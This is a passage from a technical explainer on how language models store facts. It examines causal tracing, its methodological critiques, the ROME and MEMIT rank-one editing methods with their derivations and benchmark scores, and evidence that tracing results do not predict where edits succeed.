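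The tracing results support the hypothesis better than this conjecture. If GPT-2 XL kept each fact in a single MLP module, restoring that module's output should recover much of the probability of the correct answer. Meng and colleagues found that restoring any single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, and they concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. The conjecture can still be true, because it is about what one layer could hold, not how training distributed the existing facts. Tracing cannot test it, because that requires writing a fact into one layer, as ROME does.

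Individual traces also depart from the pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not the end of the name. Its answer for the location of Mitsubishi Electric likewise doesn't depend on "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", which suggests that the model guesses a French city from a French title. In another case, it seems to rely mainly on the word "performing" in the prompt to infer that someone plays the piano. Tracing uses statements that the model completes correctly, but an informed guess can also be correct, so some of the 1,000 statements may not involve a stored fact about the subject.

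### Noise or another name

Meng and colleagues checked whether the last subject token stood out simply because it was the last noisy one. They added noise to the following token as well, and the effect stayed at the end of the subject's name, though it was somewhat weaker. They also tried uniform noise and noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both gave total effects large enough for tracing, though smaller than the original ones. Noise with one standard deviation instead of three left the answer mostly intact, so there was little to restore. The main pattern also appeared in four other models, from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, although the effect peaked at different layers.

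These checks make it unlikely that the map is an artifact of one noise distribution or one network. However, they all add noise to the subject, measure probability, and restore MLP outputs in groups. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied each of these three choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

As an alternative to noise, they replaced the subject with another name. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". For each pair, they ran GPT-2 XL on a corrupted input, either the other prompt or a noisy version of the original, and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP modules at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was not prominent with name replacement, whether they measured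 probability or a difference in scores. When they varied the number of neighbouring modules restored together, the highest value was two to five times as large with noise as with name replacement.

The gap might arise because noise disrupts the network so badly that the tracing results become unreliable. It might also arise because the two corruptions remove different information. A component that only marks the end of a landmark's name, for example, can show an effect under noise but almost none when one landmark replaces another.

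If the second explanation is right, both maps are correct, but only the one from name replacement concerns what distinguishes one subject's fact from another's. That would still weaken the case for storage, because much of the original peak would reflect general processing of names. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results under noise are illusory, and they found that noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. When GPT-J does addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with others produces peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise.

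### Probability or a difference in scores

The *logit difference* is the model's score (*logit*) for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. It was also the measure for the name task. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the components' contributions to a logit difference approximately add up. Their contributions to a probability, however, depend heavily on the starting probability. Raising the logit of "Seattle" by 1 while keeping the other logits fixed increases its probability from 1% to 2.7%, but from 20% to 40%. In an average over many prompts, the second case counts about twelve times as much as the first, although the component raised the logit by the same amount in both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that maps based on probability tend to look too sharp.

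Zhang and Nanda measured how this affects the comparison between tokens. They added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by that for the middle tokens of the subject's name:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise, the last subject token has the larger total when the measure is probability, as in the original combination, but the middle tokens do when it is logit difference. The claim that recall happens specifically at the end of the subject's name therefore depends partly on the measure.

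However, logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so appear to help the right one. Under noise, there is no natural wrong answer to compare with, so Zhang and Nanda borrowed the one from the paired prompt. The value of 0.77 may therefore be no more trustworthy than 1.74. The most reliable of the four is 1.22, since it comes from a comparison with a real alternative name that has its own answer, and it still favours the last subject token, though only slightly.

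Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Probability can't fall below zero, so once corruption has reduced it to nearly nothing, restoring a harmful component can barely lower it further. In the tracing experiment, the average probability after corruption is about 8.5%, so it can fall by less than half as much as it would rise in a full recovery.

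### Ten layers or one

The result for MLP modules depends on restoring ten of them together. The group around layer 17 runs from layer 13 to layer 22, a fifth of the network. Zhang and Nanda point out that such a result applies to the whole group, not to the layer at its centre.

They compared restoring neighbouring layers together with a more cautious calculation, in which they restored each MLP module alone and then added up the effects. Single layers had only a weak peak, at layer 15. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, restoring groups of three, five and ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as adding up the single effects. The probability scale would be expected to produce some excess, because several small increases in a logit can have a disproportionately large effect on probability. But restoring a group also typically gave a peak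 at least 20% higher across the other combinations of corruption and measure, so the scale is probably not the only reason.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two other explanations. Several layers may jointly carry out a computation that none of them can complete alone, which would make the group the right unit to study. Or restoring the layers together may just keep corrupted information out. If an experimenter restores only the MLP output in layer 15, the MLPs in layer 16 and the following layers still add outputs computed partly from noise. Restoring all ten layers replaces these outputs as well. The peak then partly measures how much damage the restoration prevents, rather than how much of the fact those modules supply.

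ROME edits one matrix in one layer, while the tracing evidence for the middle MLP modules comes from restoring them in groups of ten. Choosing a layer near the centre of the group with the largest effect is reasonable, but tracing doesn't show that this layer holds the fact or contributes more than its neighbours.

### Activations the model never produces

Noisy embeddings correspond to no word, so the network's computations on them may be unlike any it performed in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on the name task. In clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averages 0.58. When noise corrupts the repeated name, their attention to the two names is almost equal, at 0.26 for the right one and 0.21 for the other. Replacing the repeated name with the other one preserves the usual attention pattern, with the names' roles exchanged.

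The difference persists when experimenters restore activations in the corrupted run. After name replacement, restoring the output of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name fully recovers the logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). Under noise, it recovers only 0.49. An experimenter using noise would therefore conclude that these heads matter about half as much as name replacement indicates. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns names rather than facts, but it shows how noise can distort an estimate as well as change what it measures.

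In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that patching can produce unusual activations even when both prompts are ordinary. In a simple example, a model's normal activations for some category fill a disc of radius r, with one activation at the disc's rightmost point and another at its topmost point. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second produces an activation √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc. They measured the same kind of departure from normal activations for three common intervention methods in real networks.

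Similar concerns apply to causal tracing, though it isn't one of those three methods. Restoring a whole residual-stream vector inserts a vector that the model did produce, but places it alongside corrupted vectors at other tokens that never occur with it. Restoring MLP outputs departs further from normal computation, because the model then adds clean outputs to a residual stream that still contains noise. Even with name replacement, the restored run mixes activations from two sentences.

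Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. It becomes a problem if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that ordinary inputs never switch on. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input numbers and a unit that computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The normal inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for category A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for category B. The unit outputs zero for all four. An experimenter tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average A input minus the average B input, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the network answers "A" only because of that output. The intervention produces the expected result through a mechanism that the network never uses to recognise an A.

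Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which directions in activation space to exchange. During learning, they penalise patched vectors that lie far from normal vectors with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the patched vectors closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy. Causal tracing doesn't learn its interventions, so the penalty can't be applied to it directly. Grant and colleagues also stress that smaller departures from normal vectors reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

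The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean and spread of a component's normal activations. It flags a patched activation that is more than two standard deviations from that mean, accounting for correlations between the activation's entries. If a flagged patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect, the library classifies the departure as harmful. This rule cannot distinguish a hidden pathway from a normal one that receives an unusual input, since both can have large effects.

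Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such warning signs by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts and become active only when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could determine whether a successful intervention had depended on them. They then scored each warning sign by how often its value was higher for a success through a planted pathway than for a genuine one, so that 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that interventions that worked through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to normal than genuine ones.

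Liu and Chen's test of the later layers did better. It repeats the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same output. If the intervention then no longer supports the answer, its original effect depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and refinements helped only in some cases.

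In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is moderately reassuring for older tracing results. However, the tasks were limited to pronouns, verb agreement and the name task, the prompts contained no noise, and the test misses unusual combinations. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was less reassuring. When Liu and Chen prevented a search method from using the directions that normally encode singular and plural, it still found ways to change the verb at the last token, and about 30% of these successes depended on abnormal activity.

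### Newer models

Outside researchers can trace only models whose weights they can access, so the newer results mostly concern open models of moderate size. The two sites that Meng and colleagues found have repeatedly appeared in these models too. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses a faster approximation of activation patching and finds an early and a late site in every language model tested. Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 model that also accepts images, shows both sites whether the subject appears as text or as a picture. But the early site lies in the early layers rather than the middle ones, extends across all the subject's tokens, and involves attention as well as MLP modules.

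Studies of Qwen models found an even larger role for attention. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention modules in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than MLP modules did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, ran causal tracing with noise on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 prompts. They found the familiar MLP effect in the middle layers at the last subject token, and a strong attention effect in roughly the first five layers at the middle and last subject tokens. The attention effect appeared in both probability and logit difference.

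Liu and colleagues conclude that attention modules store facts too, and they propose an editing method that changes both kinds of module. Their tracing results don't require this conclusion, because early attention has to combine the pieces of a name before any module can recognise the whole, and restoring its clean outputs would help even if it contained no facts. Meng and colleagues had already noticed stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They suggested that attention might store more in these models, or that the models might have to assemble the name within one or two layers because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, like GPT-J, which fits the second explanation, but depth alone would not explain why Choe and colleagues singled out the Qwen family. A direct test would compare one-token names, which need no assembly, with longer names for equally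 well-known subjects.

Other recent work finds that MLP modules still dominate. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports tracing results for four models, including Qwen and Dream, a masked diffusion model initialised from Qwen. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. All four models have an early-to-middle site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP modules, and a late site where attention dominates. Qwen and Dream also show an early attention effect, but it is secondary, which conflicts with the ranking by Choe and colleagues. The peak is also weaker in the diffusion models, so recall seems to be more spread out in them.

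The same study confirms the site in two other ways, by disabling MLP modules and by using gradients to estimate each activation's contribution. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear pattern when they compared their maps with integrated gradients, a different gradient method. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also disables components, and finds that MLP modules contribute more to factual tokens than attention modules do. Since these tests don't rely on restoring activations in a noisy run, they are better evidence for the importance of MLP modules than another causal trace would be.

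## Rank-one editing: how it works and what it achieved

Causal tracing can show that a module's output matters for an answer, but it can't show what the module's weights contain. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test the weights by rewriting W_proj in one middle layer.

### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME treats W_proj's input vector (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL) as a *key* that identifies a subject, and its output vector (1,600 numbers) as a *value* that encodes what the model associates with that subject. On this view, the matrix is a *linear associative memory*, an idea that dates back to 1972 work by James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen.

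Suppose the memory, a matrix W, should return the value v₁ for the key k₁, v₂ for k₂ and so on. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of a matrix V, a perfect memory would satisfy WK = V. If there are more keys than entries in each key, usually no matrix can do this, and the best W minimizes the total squared error between WK and V.

To add a new pair (k∗, v∗), Meng and colleagues look for a matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v∗ for k∗ and otherwise keeps the error as small as possible:

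minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

The original W minimises the same error without the constraint, so it satisfies the normal equation of least squares:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The constraint adds one term, in which Λ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers, still unknown, with as many entries as a value:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other removes V. With C as shorthand for KKᵀ, this leaves

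(Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ

and, because C is symmetric and (by assumption) invertible,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Finally, putting this into the constraint Ŵk∗ = v∗ gives

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the gap between the new value and the matrix's current output, and the denominator is a single number. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row. It is called "rank-one" because all its rows are multiples of one vector. An edit can alter all of the roughly ten million entries in W_proj, but the 8,000 numbers in the column and row determine the whole change.

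The old values V don't appear in the result, and the formula doesn't depend on the derivation's starting assumption that training had made W the best possible memory for some set of pairs. Minimising ‖ŴK − WK‖², the change to what the matrix already returns, under the same constraint gives the same Ŵ. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) and *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), a study of editing in Llama 3, both describe ROME this way, as a trade-off between preserving old outputs and memorising a new one. In this form the method works for any matrix, whether or not the matrix stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

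An editor also doesn't need the individual keys, only the matrix C. Meng and colleagues estimated C by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting the keys of 100,000 tokens. The overall scale of C doesn't affect the edit, since doubling C halves C⁻¹k∗ and doubles Λ. Because the sample included every kind of token, not just names, the formula protects the weight matrix's behaviour on ordinary text. It protects facts about other subjects only to the extent that their keys resemble those in the sample.

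### An edit in two dimensions

A small case shows which other associations an edit disturbs. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The edit should make the key k∗ = (1, 0) return v∗ = (0, 1). Then

C⁻¹k∗ = (4/3, −2/3)

(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ = 4/3

v∗ − Wk∗ = (−1, 1)

Λ = (−3/4, 3/4)

and the new matrix Ŵ has the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

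| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

This may seem backwards, because the edit changes the output for the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, but not for the key (0.5, 1), which overlaps with it.

The explanation is in C. For any key k, the edited matrix returns

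Ŵk = Wk + α(k)(v∗ − Wk∗), where α(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗

so every key gets the same correction, scaled by a number α that is 1 for the edited key. In the example, α is the key's first entry minus half its second. The 0.5 in C means that the two entries tend to be active together: if the second entry is 1, the best linear guess for the first is 0.5. The number α measures how far the first entry exceeds that guess. For (0.5, 1) the excess is zero and nothing changes. For (0, 1) it is −0.5, so the output moves half as far as that of the edited key, in the opposite direction.

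A memory that contains only the keys (0.87, 0) and (0.5, 1) would have this C, to within rounding. The formula keeps the output for (0.5, 1), which is in the memory, and changes the output for (0, 1), which isn't. Using the identity matrix in place of C would have kept the output for (0, 1) and changed the output for (0.5, 1) to (0, 1.5). Both versions change the output for (0.87, 0), because it points in the same direction as the edited key and the map is linear.

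The same principle applies with 6,400 dimensions, although there is much more room to keep keys apart. The further α is from zero for another subject's key, the more an edit to the Space Needle affects that subject. The formula keeps these effects small on average over the sampled text, but it does not guarantee a small effect on any particular neighbour.

### Finding the key and the value

In the published code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, an edit request consists of a sentence with a gap for the subject ("… plays the sport of"), the subject ("LeBron James"), and the new answer ("football"). The request doesn't include the old answer. The editor has to produce k∗ and v∗ from these three items.

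To get the key, Meng and colleagues run text ending with the subject's name through the model and record the neuron pattern in the chosen layer at the last subject token. Because this pattern depends somewhat on the words before the name, they put short random texts generated by the model in front of it and average the results. According to the paper's main text, they used 50 random texts of two to ten tokens, but according to an appendix, they used 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The averaging helps only moderately. Without the random texts, their combined score for edits, explained below, falls from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding texts of 50 tokens raises it only to 89.3.

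The value takes more work. They run the original model on the prompt, overwrite the MLP output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and let the remaining layers finish. Gradient descent then adjusts z, leaving all weights alone, to minimise

L(z) = average of −log P_z(o∗ | x_j + p) + D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here P_z is the model's prediction with z inserted, P is its normal prediction, p is the prompt, the x_j are the random texts, o∗ is the new object and p′ is a prompt of the form "The Space Needle is a". The average is small when the model confidently predicts "Paris" after every random text. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises a vector that would stop the model from describing the Space Needle as a tower, a problem Meng and colleagues call *essence drift*. The search runs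 for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. If the penalty were zero, a loss of 0.05 would correspond to a probability of about 95% for the new answer.

After computing k∗ and v∗, the editor calculates Ŵ from the formula and replaces W_proj with it. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics processor.

The value v∗ is whatever vector makes the later layers output "Paris", and it is found using gradients that pass through all of those layers. The procedure does not examine how the model represents being in Paris for the Louvre or any other Parisian landmark. v∗ may resemble the vector that the model would have produced if it had learnt during training that the Space Needle is in Paris, but the method neither requires nor checks this.

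### The edit as an automatic activation intervention

Whenever the edited matrix receives the key k∗, it returns v∗, the vector that the experimenter inserted by hand during the search. As long as α is close to zero at the other tokens, the edited model therefore computes what the original model would compute if someone overwrote that MLP output with v∗.

In practice, the key for "Space Needle" varies a little with the words before it, so α is near 1 and the matrix adds most of the correction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) derives a similar expression for patching MLP neurons along a single direction, where the output also moves along one fixed vector, by an amount that depends on one number computed from the neurons.

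This equivalence nearly guarantees efficacy, because the search has already found a vector that makes the original model give the new answer to this prompt. A high efficacy score therefore mainly confirms that the search succeeded and that the key in the prompt is close to the average key.

Generalisation is a more demanding test, but it often doesn't test the key. Only paraphrases with different words before the subject's name do that. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle is located in the city of" start with the same words, and a GPT model processes the name without access to what follows. The key at "le", the last token of the name, is therefore identical in both, and so is the module's new output. Whether both sentences end in "Paris" depends on what the later layers do with that output.

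The edited layer also produces the same new output in every other sentence about the Space Needle, including ones about its height or architect. The penalty in the search covers only the prompt "The Space Needle is a". Specificity depends on α, and thus on how much the model's keys differ between subjects.

### Scores on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on *zsRE* (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset used in earlier work on editing. In a typical record, the model has to learn that the Panzer 58 entered service in 1958. The record also contains a reworded version of the question and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL. The KE and MEND methods train an additional network to predict suitable weight changes.

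| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| KE, trained on zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

ROME does well on zsRE but isn't the best at paraphrases. The last column hardly distinguishes the methods, because an edit is unlikely to affect a randomly chosen question. The facts in zsRE are also true, and an earlier study had found that the answers in such benchmarks often already have a high probability under the model.

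For a harder test, the team built *CounterFact*, a set of 21,919 false statements. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Two paraphrases test generalisation. Ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, test specificity, because an edit is most likely to do damage to related subjects like these.

The scores count comparisons, not correct answers. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", and generalisation is the same for the paraphrases. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which "Ankara" still has the higher probability. These are the results for 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL:

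| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME's specificity of 75.4 is close to the unedited model's 78.1. Plain fine-tuning gives the new answer for many subjects that should have kept the old one. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any single weight can move, mostly avoids this but fails on half the paraphrases. Training MEND on CounterFact raises its generalisation to 97.0 but lowers its specificity to 5.5. On GPT-J, ROME scores 99.9 for efficacy, 99.1 for generalisation and 78.9 for specificity on 2,000 records, while the specificity of plain fine-tuning drops to 10.3.

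The method almost guarantees high efficacy, so the other two scores together matter more. They show that the model's keys at the last subject token are distinct enough for one linear correction to pick out one subject, and that the later layers can use the new value in sentences that were not used to find it. The new fact is weaker in those sentences, though. After a ROME edit, the probability of the new object exceeds that of the old by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by 62.7 points on the paraphrases. Scores that only record which object is more probable do not reflect this difference.

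The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layer or module. Both fine-tuning baselines also change only W_proj in a single layer, but unlike ROME, they don't use random texts, penalize essence drift or use C to protect other keys. Any of these differences could account for part of ROME's advantage.

### What edited models write

Meng and colleagues also let the edited models write freely. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed the same. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby. These continuations draw on other things the model associates with medicine and Scotland, so the edits did more than insert a word after a particular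 phrase.

Other samples show essence drift despite the penalty. When ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one GPT-2 XL sample described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Text from GPT-J, a larger model, still described it as a game.

Fifteen volunteers ranked texts for 50 such edits, giving 150 rankings for consistency with the new fact and 150 for fluency. They ranked ROME's text as more consistent than constrained fine-tuning's 1.8 times as often as the reverse, but were 1.3 times less likely to rank it as more fluent. The automatic measure of fluency, which detects repetition, had shown practically no difference between the two. The consistency result is less impressive than it seems, because the volunteers didn't compare ROME with plain fine-tuning, which had done better than constrained fine-tuning on paraphrases.

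### The sweep over layers and tokens

To test whether the location suggested by tracing matters, Meng and colleagues repeated ROME in GPT-2 XL at different combinations of layer and token, taking the key from the chosen token each time. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was best at the 18th layer, which is probably the layer 17 at the centre of the tracing peak, since the paper numbers layers from 0 in its layer-by-layer results. Edits at other tokens generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

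Meng and colleagues think this agreement confirms that the MLP modules found by tracing store the facts. They write that it suggests an "accurate understanding not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". In their abstract, they more cautiously describe "an important role for mid-layer feed-forward modules".

ROME's use of keys would predict much of the pattern across tokens, regardless of where the facts are stored. A key taken at "Space" can't distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle, so an edit there should spill over to other subjects. A key taken after the name depends on the wording of the sentence, so an edit there should fail on paraphrases that use different words. The last subject token is the only place where the key can contain the full name but nothing after it. The rival architectural explanation, that the middle layers are the best place to edit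 wherever the fact is stored, also fits the sweep.

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for their fine-tuning baselines by trying many of them on 50 records. In GPT-2 XL, the best was layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the constrained version. In GPT-J, it was layer 21 of 28 for plain fine-tuning. The best layer in GPT-2 XL thus moves from the middle of the network to the bottom when the method changes from rank-one editing to fine-tuning, which suggests that it is not simply the layer where the fact is stored.

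Meng and colleagues also compared editing the middle MLP with editing late attention. They applied constrained fine-tuning to the attention weights of layer 33, near the centre of the late site found by tracing, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model did so when prompted with the edited sentence, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still called the tower a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome and put it opposite St Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues conclude that the middle MLP modules recall facts, while late attention only helps to select the next word. However, the two edits differ in method as well as location. Constrained fine-tuning also failed on about half the paraphrases when applied to MLP weights, so the poor result for attention may come from the method. Separating the effects of method and location would require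 the same kind of edit at both sites.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts under the name MEMIT. In place of the strict condition Ŵk∗ = v∗, MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together, which gives the change

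Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the gaps between the new values and the current outputs, and C₀ plays the role of C. The size of C₀ now matters, because it sets how much weight the old associations have against the new ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to C, the edited key would return about (0.43, 0.57) instead of (0, 1), so the output would move 57% of the way to the new value.

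MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. Module outputs add up, so several small changes can replace one large one. In GPT-J, the edited layers are 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose using the experiment that freezes MLP outputs. They find a target for the residual stream after layer 8 by gradient descent, much as in ROME. They then edit layer 3 to make a sixth of the required change, recompute the activations, edit layer 4 to make a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which makes the rest.

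After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scores 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for specificity, compared with 83.5 for specificity in the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scores between 50.2 and 50.4 on all three, which is what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. ROME works well for up to ten edits and starts to degrade at 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that specificity also declines steadily under MEMIT when edits are made one after another. With a few edits, ROME generalises slightly better than MEMIT, probably because of its strict condition. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* tests this difference by building EMMET, which imposes the strict condition on many facts at once, and finds that EMMET performs about as well as MEMIT.

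A model can also score well despite severe damage. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 facts scores 99.4 for efficacy and 77.0 for generalisation, but the resulting model can no longer write coherent text. MEMIT edits, like ROME edits, work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about Tim Cook doesn't change its answer when asked who runs Apple.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the sweep with MEMIT, inserting 500 facts at a time into two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Attention runs in both directions in these models, so every token of a name can draw on the whole name. Edits still worked best at the last subject token, but they also worked well at the first token, and much less well after the name. This fits the explanation based on keys, since the first token should be a poor place to edit only if the model can't yet use the rest of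 the name there.

The study also shows how closely an edit depends on the computation it was optimised for. Edits with one-token answers succeeded, but those with longer answers failed much more often than in comparable GPT-style models. A masked diffusion model reveals a long answer in stages, and the search for the value had covered only the stage at which the whole answer is hidden. Including the intermediate stages restored much of the performance without changing the edit's location.

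Edits to the diffusion models succeeded over a broad range of layers and were strongest in the early-to-middle ones. This range overlaps with the site identified with causal tracing in the same models but doesn't match it exactly, so the layers to edit were chosen by testing them directly.

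## Whether tracing predicts where an edit succeeds

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and if that is the best place to edit it, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact that traces to layer 6 than for one that traces to layer 18. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for individual facts and found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success.

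### One fact at a time

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. GPT-J completed 32.6% of the prompts correctly, which left 652 facts that the model knew. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the effect for the layer in the middle. They then scaled it to make facts comparable:

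tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

P is the probability of the true object. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success was the *rewrite score*, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieved:

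rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, while Meng and colleagues count from 0 and call these layers 3 to 8.) Many of the 652 facts had their tracing peak outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still edited nearly all of those facts successfully at layer 6, its default layer for GPT-J, where the average rewrite score was 99%. If tracing were a good guide to where edits succeed, ROME should have done worse on them.

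Across the 652 facts, the correlation between a layer's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The negative sign probably doesn't mean much, because the correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variance and shrank to −0.006 when Hase and colleagues used the unscaled measures from the original ROME paper.

They then pooled all the layers and fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in the rewrite score each variable could explain:

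| Predictor | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Someone who knows which layer was edited therefore gains only 0.1 percentage points of explained variance from also knowing the tracing effect.

### Why the averages agreed

Meng and colleagues had compared average tracing effects with average edit success, and both were high in the middle layers. Such agreement is possible even if tracing says nothing about the best layer for a particular fact, as this example with invented numbers shows:

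| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 18 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fact B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On average, layer 6 has both the larger tracing effect and the more successful edits. But fact B has its larger tracing effect at layer 18 and is still easier to edit at layer 6. Choosing the layer with the larger tracing effect for each fact would therefore work less well than always editing layer 6.

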